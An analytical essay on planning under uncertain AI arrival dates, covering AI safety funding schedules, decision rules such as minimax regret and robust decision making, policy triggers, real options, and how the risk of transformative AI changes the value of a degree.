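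This comparison leaves out leverage. In his essay for Forethought, Ord concedes that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late. In the worked example, a quick project that helps whenever AI arrives is worth 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. A five-year project misses early arrival and is worth only 0.8, so it has to be 1.75 times as good to match the quick one. The risk of finishing too late raises the required ratio from 1 to 1.25, and neglect raises it to 1.75.

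That is still far below 10, so the argument depends mainly on whether slow projects are that much better. Ord's examples, which include Giving What We Can and the field of AI governance, all succeeded, but many attempts to found a field or a movement fail. If one in five succeeds, a success has to be worth nearly nine times as much as the quick project for the expected advantage to reach 1.75. The best slow projects are worth that much, but a typical one may not be. Ord's guess that a slow project remains someone's best option only about half the time is suitably cautious.

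Ord also thinks people avoid slow projects partly because they imagine feeling like a "chump" if AI arrives in year four. They might regret the choice then, but it could still have been right given what they knew. People who want to limit regret itself, or who don't trust the probabilities, need a different rule.

### How fast a funder should spend

A researcher can't save this year's work for later, but a funder can invest this year's money and spend it in 2035. Cook and Corlouer built a model of that choice. They treat everyone who funds AI safety as a single funder trying to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. In its simplest form, the model is

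$$\dot M = rM - x, \qquad \dot R = x^{\eta}, \qquad U = \int_0^\infty \frac{p(t)}{1+e^{-l(R(t)-R_0)}}\,dt$$

$M$ is the funder's money, $r$ the return on it and $x$ the rate of spending. Spending builds up a stock of research, $R$, with diminishing returns set by $\eta$. $p(t)$ is the probability that AGI arrives at time $t$, and the rest of the integral is the chance that AGI goes well given the research done by then. That chance follows an S-shaped curve, on which early research helps little, further research helps a lot, and the gains then level off. A computer searches for the spending schedule that maximizes $U$.

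The full model adds a second stock, influence over AI developers, which becomes more expensive as others compete for it. It also discounts by 2% a year for other catastrophes. Users set about 40 inputs. By default, doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research, and the funder starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and 8.5% later. Cook says he thought about each input for at least five minutes, and sometimes no longer.

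The table shows the best average annual spending rate for 2022–2030, as a share of the funder's capital. AGI arriving in 2022 would have had a 4% chance of going well in the "hard" row and a 25% chance in the "easy" row.

| Making AGI go well is | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

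A hard problem calls for the fastest spending when the date is near and the slowest when it is far off. If AGI is close, the funder has no time to save and should buy all the research it can. If AGI is far away, modest spending now would leave the funder on the flat part of the S-shaped curve, so it should save until it can afford to reach the steep part.

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3%. Across their nine cases, the best schedule did 2% to 39% better than spending 4% a year forever. When Cook later replaced the fixed inputs with ranges, the best constant rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards.

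*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes an earlier model with lower spending rates, which peaked at 3% a year for a 2050 median and reached only 5% when the median was ten years away. One important difference is that this model values money left over after AGI arrives. An earlier draft gave it no value and spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes the whole budget. So how fast a funder spends depends partly on whether money will still be useful after AGI, as well as on when AGI comes. One reason to hold some money back would be to buy AI labour during an intelligence explosion, which Taylor and MacAskill discuss in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026).

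Keeping a reserve for the last months doesn't necessarily mean spending less now. Cook and Corlouer tested a "fire alarm", a period in which funders know that AGI is imminent. Their measure of success rose by 36% when funders had six months' warning and could spend 10% of the money in that time, and by 56% when they had a year's warning and could spend 20%. To their surprise, the alarm also increased the best rate of spending beforehand, probably because they assumed that research and influence built up earlier would make last-minute work more productive.

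Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out safety research that other people pay for. If governments and AI companies do a lot of it, the funder's choices matter much less, especially if AGI arrives late. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI and that AI doesn't speed up safety research. It holds the rate of diminishing returns fixed, although funders in 2022 were short of good projects and could have paid to create more.

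### What has changed since 2022

Those percentages are not reliable as current advice. Cook and Corlouer based their 4 billion dollar estimate on wealth of which more than half belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed less than three weeks after they published. Their shortest timeline put the median arrival date eight years away, and some forecasters now expect comparable AI in little more than a year. Their model also assigned almost no probability to arrival in its first few years, and they acknowledged that adding some would raise the early spending rate.

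The rising value of AI companies is creating large new fortunes for philanthropy. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that a further $40 billion a year depended on two companies listing their shares. Anthropic has since gone public. It has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Not all of this will go to AI safety. But a fixed percentage of a funder's capital is a poor spending target when that capital can multiply within months, because there may not be enough good projects to absorb the money.

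Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is already calling for founders to start ambitious AI safety organisations through its *Project Tailwind*. It has explained its reasons for spending early most clearly in global health. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, expects much more money to arrive in that field over the next few years. That makes a dollar worth more now, before other donors have paid for the best opportunities. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand before they can use larger sums. Both reasons apply to AI safety, where a short timeline would make it more urgent to give organisations time to grow.

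The new wealth is also risky, because much of the money for AI safety depends on the leading AI companies. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asks how likely these companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted reported an estimate of 10% from Claude. A crash would probably come with slower AI progress and later arrival of advanced AI, and Forethought thinks funders can do more good if it arrives later. Funders could therefore have less money if they have ten years to use it than if they have no time to spend it. Another person Chen consulted suggested that money would matter less after a crash. But new organisations would still need funding to survive until AI progress resumed, so funders have reason to set aside several years' support for them now.

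Inside AI companies, computing power is often the scarcer resource. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. Taking computing power from capability research delays more powerful AI, but taking it from customers does not. In Gan's baseline, the company moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly near the start. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The best rule he tested that also slowed capability research did less than one percentage point better. The results depend on his assumptions about how quickly safety research pays off, but like Cook and Corlouer's, they favour starting early.

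### What a better forecast is worth

Better forecasts would improve all of these decisions, but mostly when they change someone's mind by a lot. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) uses a spending model to compare two views of AI timelines, one with a median of 2027 and the other 2039. A funder who was nearly certain of the later date, then became convinced of the earlier one and changed its spending to match, improved its chance of success by 40%. The opposite change in view improved it by 20%. These are relative gains, so a 40% improvement would turn a 20% chance of success into 28%.

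Cook is inconsistent about who gains more from adjusting their spending after a mistaken forecast. In his summary it is funders who wrongly expected a late date, but in his discussion it is people who were wrongly confident of an early one. In both versions, small changes matter little. When a funder's confidence in one view moved by less than ten percentage points, adjusting its spending gained almost nothing.

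The worked example shows the same pattern. Suppose returns grow with the square root of effort, and a planner who gives early arrival a 20% chance has put 36% of her effort into preparing for early arrival. The table shows how much she would gain by switching to the best split if the probability were different.

| Better estimate of early arrival | Best share for early arrival | Gain from switching |
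|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 1% |
| 30% | 62% | 4% |
| 80% | 99% | 51% |

Near the best split, moving some effort from one range to the other loses about as much as it gains, so small errors in the split do little harm. The November news was large enough to matter, since in March Kokotajlo had put the probability of arrival by 2027 at only about 10%. Anyone who trusts the new forecast should change how they divide their effort, but someone whose estimate moved from 20% to 25% can keep their current plan.

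Some decisions don't need the better forecast. Cook thought funders in 2022 were spending too slowly even for the 2039 median, so they should have sped up whichever view was right. Forecasting also takes time. If arrival is 13 months away, six weeks of forecasting uses about a tenth of the remaining time, and the plan has to improve by about 11% to make up for it. On the square-root figures, the planner's estimate would have to rise by nearly 20 points to produce that improvement.

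## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be trusted

Rough probabilities are enough for the calculations above, but some planners have none they would defend. A ministry whose advisers give dates 20 years apart may never agree on how likely each date is. Decision theorists have developed rules for such cases. The simplest need only a list of options, a list of possible futures and an estimate of how well each option would do in each future.

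### Maximin and minimax regret

Suppose a household can prepare only for automation, prepare only for a singularity, split its effort, or wait. The table gives invented payoffs for each option if transformative AI arrives early, arrives in the middle of the household's working life, or does not arrive during it. The number in brackets is the option's *regret*, the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available in that future.

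| Option | Early arrival | Middle arrival | No arrival | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation only | 2 (6) | 7 (0) | 10 (0) | 2 | 6 |
| Singularity only | 8 (0) | 5 (2) | 1 (9) | 1 | 9 |
| Split | 6 (2) | 7 (0) | 7 (3) | 6 | 3 |
| Wait | 0 (8) | 4 (3) | 8 (2) | 0 | 8 |

The household can start by discarding any option that another one beats in every future. This eliminates waiting, because preparing only for automation gives a better result in all three columns. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) reports near-consensus on discarding such options, but says there is no single best way to choose among those that remain.

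One way is *maximin*, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied. The household finds each option's worst payoff and picks the option whose worst payoff is highest:

$$\max_{c}\,\min_{s}\; w(c,s)$$

where $w(c,s)$ is the payoff of option $c$ in future $s$. The split wins, since its worst payoff is 6. Leonard Savage, another statistician, reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and thought it too pessimistic to consider only the worst case. He suggested what people now call *minimax regret*. The household finds the best payoff in each column (8, 7 and 10), subtracts every other payoff in the column from it, and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

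$$\min_{c}\,\max_{s}\,\Big[\max_{d} w(d,s) - w(c,s)\Big]$$

The split wins again, with a largest regret of 3.

The two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose early arrival also lowers everyone's score by ten points, however they prepared. The early column becomes −8, −2, −4 and −10, and the best option under maximin is now to prepare only for a singularity. The regrets stay the same, because no preparation could have avoided the loss. A singularity might be bad whatever a household does, so regret is the more sensible measure here. Maximin also makes it very hard to try anything new. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows how well the current policy works but not how well its replacement would. Under maximin, the planner keeps the current policy whatever the evidence, because the new one could be worse.

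Policy discussions often use "regret" more loosely. The Federation of American Scientists held a meeting of US lawmakers and experts on AGI that looked for "no-regrets" actions (FAS, 2026). A literal no-regrets action would have a zero in every bracket, and no option in the table does.

The steps are the same with many more futures. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) tested climate policies this way. It found the best schedule of emissions cuts for each modelled state of the world, then measured the regret of using that schedule in the others. Choosing the schedule with the smallest maximum regret led to faster cuts.

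A household that did trust some probabilities might choose differently. With chances of 20% for early arrival, 40% for middle and 40% for none, preparing only for automation has an expected value of 7.2 and the split has 6.8. Compared with automation only, the split gains 4 points if arrival is early, ties in the middle and loses 3 if there is no arrival. Its expected value is therefore higher only if

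$$4\,p_{\text{early}} > 3\,p_{\text{none}}$$

or in words, if early arrival is more than three quarters as likely as none. Ord is almost exactly on that line. He gives about 20% to the next five years, and his distribution implies roughly 28% for no arrival in the next 45 years, three quarters of which is 21%. The blend of his forecast with that of Lifland and colleagues put 39% on arrival before 2028 alone. On that figure, the split is better than automation only unless the chance of no arrival is above 52%.

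### How an unused option can change the choice

A fifth option for the household would be to borrow heavily to train for a profession that pays extremely well, but only after decades. Its payoff is 0 if arrival is early or in the middle, and 16 if there is none. Adding this option raises the best payoff in the last column from 10 to 16, so every other option's regret there rises by 6.

| Option | Early arrival | Middle arrival | No arrival | Largest regret | Largest regret before |
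|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation only | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Singularity only | 0 | 2 | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Split | 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Wait | 8 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Gamble | 8 | 7 | 0 | 8 | – |

Minimax regret now favours preparing only for automation, although neither that option nor the split has changed and the household still doesn't take the gamble. The split now ranks below even waiting, which the household had already ruled out. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954, and it is the rule's main weakness. An adviser who wanted the household to prepare only for automation could get that recommendation by adding a far-fetched option to the list.

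Defenders reply that the list of options is relevant information. Dominitz and Manski like minimax regret because it limits how far a choice can fall short of the best available option, which depends on what is on the list. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) similarly measures regret by the loss from not switching to another available act. If the household could have earned 16, choosing the split would leave it 9 points worse off in a world without transformative AI, and it would be odd to ignore that loss.

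This reply works only for options that the household could and would take, which rules out a loan that no bank would make. The household should remove unrealistic options before calculating anything, and then check whether its choice stays the same when it adds or drops the doubtful ones. If the choice keeps changing, the rule has not determined which option to take.

Averaging the regrets instead of taking the largest would avoid the problem, and the climate study used this as an alternative. Adding the gamble raises every other option's average regret by the same two points, so their order stays the same and the split still ranks first. But averaging amounts to assigning each of the three futures a probability of one third.

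### How probabilities come back in

Critics say that minimax regret implicitly assumes probabilities too. If the household compares only the split and preparing for automation alone, it picks the split, because the split's largest regret is 3 and the alternative's is 4. Someone who thought early arrival and no arrival equally likely would make the same choice. Similarly, the ordinal-voting study found that its minimax-regret planner chooses exactly as if the new policy's expected value were at the midpoint of its possible range.

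The choice also depends on which futures are listed. If the household drops the column for early arrival, preparing only for automation has no regret, so the rule selects it. Someone therefore has to decide whether early arrival is credible enough to include. Once it is included, the rule treats a chance of one in a thousand the same as an even chance.

The method in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) counts the scenarios in which a measure helps. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues concede there that, without explicit weights, the mix of scenarios acts as the weighting. They cite 15 scenarios that the US government used for emergency planning, 12 of which involved terrorism. This made measures against terrorism look more useful than they would have on a broader list. Minimax regret is less sensitive to repeated scenarios, because adding 11 near-copies of one doesn't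 change the largest regret. However, adding a single extreme scenario can change it.

Dominitz and Manski think the list should include all the futures that the evidence leaves credible, and only those. They quote the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. A planner who took that as certain would have considered only one future. But if planners list every imaginable future, they can rule out few options, because almost any option is best in some of them. Dominitz and Manski admit that the difficulty then lies in deciding which futures are credible.

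The critics are right that every rule requires some judgement about likelihood, but for arrival dates that judgement is fairly easy, because few informed people would rule out any of the three columns. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) reports that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development couldn't rule out any of its scenarios for AI up to 2030, which ranged from a plateau to accelerating progress. A ministry can also work backwards from the payoffs. To choose between the two best options, its advisers only need to agree on whether early arrival is more than three quarters as likely as no arrival, and they may manage that even if they never agree on the chance of early arrival.

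All these rules share one limit. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of research on policy choice, says that a minimax-regret guarantee applies to the method used to produce a recommendation and gives no information about how any particular recommendation will turn out.

### Robust decision making

A small table doesn't show how uncertain its payoffs are. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND developed a method for such cases, robust decision making, and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Planners look for the futures in which a plan would fail, then try to fix the plan. They want a *robust strategy*, one that does acceptably well across all the futures considered, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

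The usual alternative is to rank the risks by likelihood and prepare for the top ones. Mengesha and colleagues point out that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms could spread the disease, as happened with Covid-19.

Robust decision making has five steps:

1. List the goals, the options and the uncertain quantities, and build a model that connects them.
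2. Run each option through hundreds or thousands of combinations of the uncertain quantities.
3. Search the results for the conditions under which the option misses its goals.
4. Change the option to remove that weakness, or add a hedge against it, and run the model again.
5. Compare the improved options and decide which of the remaining weaknesses to accept.

The 20-year-old's degree makes a simple example. It costs her 140,000 dollars over four years, and she doesn't know when AI will arrive or how much the degree will add to her pay. Suppose she tries arrival dates from 5 to 45 years away, in steps of five, and pay rises of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 a year. In 6 of the 27 combinations she loses money, and all six satisfy

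$$T < 4 + \frac{140{,}000}{g}$$

where $T$ is the number of years until arrival and $g$ is the yearly rise in pay. At 10,000 a year she needs 18 years, and at 30,000 she needs less than nine. So she is most exposed when early arrival coincides with a small pay rise, and she could look for a course that leads to better pay or that she can leave halfway with a useful qualification. The 6 out of 27 isn't a probability. If she had tried every year from 1 to 10, many more of the runs would have failed.

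Planners can do a rougher version by hand, by testing a policy against a detailed story of the future. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends this, with questions such as what happens if timelines are longer and China has time to build its own chip supply chain. In one scenario, the project's forecasters had the US and China agree to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. They then realised that much of the technology for verifying such an agreement didn't exist yet, so they added a crash programme to develop it. Writing a scenario can expose a missing step like this, but each scenario covers only one future.

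A plan that works across a range of dates could still depend heavily on other assumptions, such as whether the first to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage, so it helps to vary those too. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants planned a US government response to an AGI scenario. Those who believed in a lasting first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

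### Adaptive policy pathways

Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel, Warren Walker and Judith ter Maat developed dynamic adaptive policy pathways (2013) with Dutch water management in mind. The method is designed for plans that people can change along the way. Planners list the possible measures and work out the conditions under which each would stop being good enough. They then map which measures can follow which, and start with one that leaves good options for the next step. Finally, they choose what to monitor and set *triggers* in advance. A trigger is a measured value at which a prepared response starts.

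The method suits unknown dates because the plan depends on conditions rather than years. If a dike can cope with half a metre of sea-level rise, planners need to replace it when the rise approaches half a metre, whether in 2060 or 2100. Similarly, a government might rely on voluntary safety tests while people do most AI research, and prepare a law requiring inspections in case AI takes over most of it.

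A trigger has to come early enough for the response to be ready in time. If the measured quantity doubles every $d$ months and the response takes $L$ months to prepare, the trigger should be at

$$x_{\text{trigger}} = x_{\text{needed}} \times 2^{-L/d}$$

where $x_{\text{needed}}$ is the level at which the response must be working. With a doubling time of four months and a year of preparation, the trigger is one eighth of that level. Fast progress and slow institutions therefore push triggers down to levels at which the problem still looks small, and at which false alarms are more likely.

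In *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies contain only part of such a plan. They control whether one company releases a model but include no shared triggers or agreed responses outside the company. Mengesha expects this to lead to paralysis or improvisation in a crisis.

### When waiting has value

Waiting did badly in the table partly because the table left out the value of learning. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), treat the chance to invest later as something valuable that a firm gives up when it invests. A positive expected profit is therefore not enough to justify investing now. The firm should do so only if it expects to gain more than it would by waiting for news and investing only if the news is good.

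Suppose a preparation costs 100,000 dollars, which the buyer can't get back. It has a 50% chance of being worth 300,000 dollars, and otherwise it is worthless. Buying it now has an expected gain of 50,000 dollars. If waiting a year cost nothing and would reveal which outcome was true, she would buy only if the preparation was worth 300,000 dollars, and her expected gain would be 100,000 dollars.

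In reality the evidence may settle nothing, and AI may arrive too soon. If she goes ahead after an inconclusive year, the advantage of waiting is

$$(1-h)\,s\,(1-q)\,c \;-\; h\,N$$

Here $h$ is the chance that waiting a year makes the preparation too late, $s$ is the chance that the year's evidence settles the question, and $q$ is the chance that the preparation is worthwhile. The preparation's unrecoverable cost is $c$, and the expected gain from acting now is $N$. The first term is the money she saves by not buying something useless, and the second is what she loses by being late.

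If $h$ is 4.4%, the yearly hazard rate from Ord's figures, waiting is better as long as the evidence has at least a 5% chance of settling the question. If $h$ is 39%, the blended chance of arrival before 2028, the required chance rises to 64%. Few people expect the next year to be that likely to settle whether a particular preparation will pay off.

Waiting is therefore most valuable when the action is hard to undo but can easily be taken later. If she could recover most of the cost, she could start now and stop later. Waiting is also more valuable when signals are informative and lead times are short. A saver who can sell shares in a day loses little by waiting for news, as long as prices haven't already moved by the time it arrives. If a preparation takes six months and a reliable warning would come two years ahead, $h$ is close to zero.

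Waiting reduces the value of preparation that takes longer than the likely warning time. Training researchers or founding an institution takes years, and Ord expects the uncertainty to last until shortly before arrival. Climate policy involves the same trade-off. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better when people learn slowly and tipping points could come soon. It cites empirical studies in which the risk of irreversible damage usually outweighs the benefit of waiting.

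The two kinds of irreversibility can favor opposite choices. A government deciding whether to let companies release a powerful model openly has good reason to wait, since a release is permanent. But it has little reason to delay hiring people who can test such models, since it can move them to other work if AI progress stalls.

Some information comes only from trying things. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares three choices for a firm considering AI, which can deploy it fully now, run a small pilot, or wait. A firm that deploys now earns money at once but pays a cost it can't recover, and its system may benefit from only part of later progress in AI. If it waits, it keeps its money but learns nothing about using AI in its own business. A pilot costs less than full deployment, and the firm learns something from it before making the larger decision. The 20-year-old could do much the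 same by taking one evening course before enrolling for four years.

The study also cites Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal's warning that not every postponed decision is a real option. To have a real option, the decision-maker needs a secure right to act later, a limit on losses and a real decision to make when the time comes. A ministry that says it will "wait and see", without choosing what to look for or when to decide, has none of the advantages that Dixit and Pindyck describe.

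*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines learning by waiting with learning by doing. Scaling up a technology teaches people about it but may spread a danger they can't undo, while waiting delays the benefits. The paper proves that, in its model, regulators get the best worst-case guarantee by capping how fast the technology can grow and adjusting the cap over time. The waiting periods that Amodei proposed for new AI models are a crude version of this idea, since they slow each step without preventing the next one.

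### What RAND calls robust and what it would watch

RAND has applied some of this thinking to AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review the forecasts and conclude that governments should treat them as scenarios to prepare for rather than dates to plan around. They call an investment robust if it is worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a completely different technology.

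Their list for governments is technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track what AI can do, and forums for international coordination. AI companies should invest in safety research and evaluation, and research funders in better forecasting and measurement. Other strategies make sense only for certain dates. Aggressive safety requirements in the near term assume early arrival, and a wait-and-see approach to workers assumes a later one.

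Sarma and colleagues also match responses to different kinds of evidence. Before companies release an AI system, security measures should respond to what it can demonstrably do, and they should assume the earlier of the plausible dates. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. Economic help can wait for visible effects such as job losses, but governments need years to build the systems that deliver it.

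They would watch five areas:

| Area | What to measure | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Novel reasoning | Scores on tests that memorisation can't solve | Whether current methods can produce general reasoning |
| Automation of AI research | Share of research tasks that AI does, and its part in new research directions | Whether AI will speed up its own development |
| Economic use | Productivity, and adoption beyond trial projects | How far economic change lags behind capability |
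| Spending on computing power | Cost of training runs, and whether larger ones still bring gains | Whether scaling up has diminishing returns |
| Sensitive capabilities | Performance on tasks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous operations | Whether AI can carry out dangerous operations as well as describe them |

They would revise plans that assume a late date if AI completed several-week software projects by itself or substantially automated more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that start a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and reached other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and none of these alone changed policy dramatically. They think people will dispute what a threshold means when AI reaches it, and that the right response will depend on circumstances nobody can foresee.

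That is a fair criticism of badly chosen thresholds, but a review that starts only at 50% could come too late. If the automated share of research doubled every year and the response took two years to prepare, it would have to be started at 12.5% to be ready by 50%. Some signals have moved since the report came out, including AI's contribution to research at Anthropic and its scores on FrontierMath, where the report had placed AI well below experts.

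The word "robust" also needs qualifying. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that, on the shortest credible timelines, many of these preparations wouldn't be ready in time. They therefore recommend starting at once and prioritizing whatever governments can do quickly. Not every precaution is a good one, either. They note that one could justify almost any spending by arguing that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much.

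Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), addresses the rivalry between countries. It proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. This would help deter conflict over AI and avoid disrupting US progress. The strategy depends less on predicting when AGI will arrive than an all-out race does, though an early arrival would leave little time to build resilience.

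### Whether anyone has tested these rules on arrival dates

No published study seems to have applied minimax regret, robust decision making or adaptive pathways to AI arrival dates. Sarma and colleagues based their list of robust investments on a literature review, without modelling the options. *Rebooting AI Governance*, a LessWrong article, proposed using methods for deep uncertainty in AI policy, but it doesn't establish which preparations would work best.

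The closest study is a pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, which tests what governments could do in an AI crisis rather than when to prepare for one. They built 28 scenarios covering loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power, and AI-enabled biological and cyber threats. They varied features such as whether anyone intended the harm, to avoid favouring the scenarios they considered most likely. They then rated government capabilities, such as shutting down a deployed AI system, on whether each would help, whether officials could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it.

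Mengesha and colleagues compared five rules for choosing among the capabilities. Under most of them, getting institutions to act and coordinating with other countries ranked at or near the top. If that result holds up, governments that disagree about risk could still agree on where to start. But under the rule that counted only measures that could stop a crisis outright, getting institutions to act qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing deployed AI systems.

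These results are tentative because the team had time to rate only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and relied on its own members' judgement. Its scenarios also fit rapid AI progress better than slow progress, so they give extra weight to futures in which these capabilities matter most. The method ranks what a government should have ready but sets no triggers for when to invest in it. Timing could matter a great deal because some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. None of those capabilities had a substitute, and officials could have improvised very few of them during the crisis.

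## Education and careers with an unknown deadline

Education is the biggest step most young people take to prepare for the future. It takes years to pay off, and they can't get the time back. A 20-year-old considering a degree therefore needs to know how much it would have to raise her pay to justify the risk that transformative AI arrives before it pays off.

### What a degree has to add

Suppose the hazard rate is 5% a year, a little above the 4.4% that Ord's figures imply for the next five years, and that she would work until she is 64. Her chance of finishing a four-year degree before arrival is 0.95 to the fourth power, or 81%. To find her expected working years, she adds up the chances that AI hasn't arrived by the end of each year. If she starts work now, the total is

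$$\sum_{t=1}^{44} 0.95^t \approx 17.0$$

If she studies first, she loses the first four terms of the sum and can expect only 13.5 working years. The degree then has to raise her pay by 26% (17.0/13.5 − 1) to match what she would have earned by starting at once. With no risk of arrival, she would be comparing 44 working years with 40, and a 10% rise would be enough.

| Hazard rate | Chance of finishing the degree | Expected working years, starting now | Expected working years, after the degree | Pay rise needed |
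|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 44 | 40 | 10% |
| 2% | 92% | 28.9 | 25.1 | 15% |
| 5% | 81% | 17.0 | 13.5 | 26% |
| 10% | 66% | 8.9 | 5.8 | 53% |

The required rise grows quickly because the degree uses up the four years she is most likely to get.

The table leaves out tuition, which takes 40,000 dollars of her savings. If the alternative is an ordinary job at 25,000 dollars a year, including tuition increases the required rise at a 5% hazard rate from 26% to 38%. Discounting later income works like a higher hazard rate. Even without tuition, a 3% annual discount increases the required rise from 26% to 40%. Income after arrival makes no difference if graduates and everyone else then receive the same amount. If savings grew enormously after arrival, early earnings would be worth more than the table implies.

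Study has benefits other than pay. The mathematician David Bessis writes in *Letter to a PhD student* that the best answer most doctoral students can give is that they are learning a lot of interesting things and having fun. A student who feels that way gets some of those benefits immediately, whatever happens later.

### The degree against the trade

The 20-year-old expects the degree to add $20,000 a year to her pay and a manual trade to add $10,000. The next table shows her expected gain from each compared with an ordinary job, assuming she pays the full cost of training even if AI arrives before she finishes.

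| Hazard rate | Median arrival | Degree | Manual trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | +366,000 | +239,000 |
| 5% | 14 years | +142,000 | +122,000 |
| 10% | 7 years | −1,000 | +42,000 |

With a known date, the degree paid for itself only if AI was more than 11 years away. With an unknown date and a 10% annual hazard rate, the median wait is seven years, but the degree still roughly breaks even because there is a 31% chance that AI takes longer than 11 years. The degree beats the trade if the hazard rate is below about 6%.

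At a 5% hazard rate, the degree would lose that lead to the trade if it added 18,500 dollars a year instead of 20,000, and ordinary automation could easily reduce graduate pay by that much. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives similar advice in *Benjamin Todd on why we’re updating our career advice* (Qureshi, 2026). He thinks a student who could become a consultant shouldn't retrain as a plumber, because the pay gap is still large and could take a long time to close. But he thinks someone who was already torn between college and a trade now has more reason to choose the trade.

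Hazard rates in real forecasts change over time. In Kokotajlo's March figures, the rate varies between 10% and 15% a year until January 2037. If it then drops to 5%, the degree gains her about $9,000 and the trade about $45,000. So even on a forecast with a median of 2030, the degree still pays off slightly, but it is no longer her best choice.

If all the unusual danger instead falls within the four years of study, and the hazard rate is 5% after that, the degree would still beat an ordinary job unless the chance of arrival in those four years was above about 74%. Someone who fully trusts the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues might well put the chance that high if nobody slows development, but someone who gives Ord's forecast much weight would not.

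She can also decide each summer whether to continue, with another year of evidence. Each year of study costs her 35,000 dollars in fees and lost wages. The calculation makes the degree look riskier than it is because it treats all four years as a single commitment.

### How uncertainty changes what people study

A student choosing a subject faces a second kind of uncertainty, because AI could affect architects very differently from plumbers. Palazzo (2026), in *Rethinking Investments in Human Capital in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, models how people choose among 14 training paths, including law, engineering, manual trades and no particular training. Each person trains in one period and works in the next. The value of path $j$, measured in logarithms of pay, is

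$$\Omega_j = E[w_j] - \frac{\rho}{2}\,\sigma_j^2$$

where $E[w_j]$ is expected pay, $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of AI's effect on demand for people with that training, and $\rho$ is how strongly people dislike risk. The second term is the risk premium, the share of pay that people would give up to be certain of the rest. Two subjects with the same expected pay can therefore attract different numbers of students. People also differ in what they enjoy, so some still choose the risky paths.

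Pay also depends on how many others choose the same career. If students avoid architecture because it looks risky, architects become scarce and those who did train can expect to earn more. Students who crowd into nursing because it looks safe hold down nurses' pay.

Palazzo estimates AI's expected effect on each path from the change between the ten-year employment projections that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics made in 2021 and in 2024. Palazzo measures the uncertainty by the gap between the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do in theory and the share it already does. A wide gap means much could still change. Palazzo then scales the variances so that the average risk premium is 10%.

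Architecture is the most uncertain path. The projections imply rising demand for architects, yet the share of people who train as architects falls by 4%, or by 7% with an average risk premium of 15%. Expected wages stay within 6% of their 2022 level in all 14 paths.

The wage changes in Palazzo's model are small mostly because the official projections changed little between 2021 and 2024. Palazzo instead attributes the narrow range of wages to offsetting forces, mainly workers moving between paths. But in the model's calibration, a 10% rise in expected demand for one small path attracts about 6% more workers and still raises their expected pay by almost 8%, so crowding removes only about a fifth of the gain.

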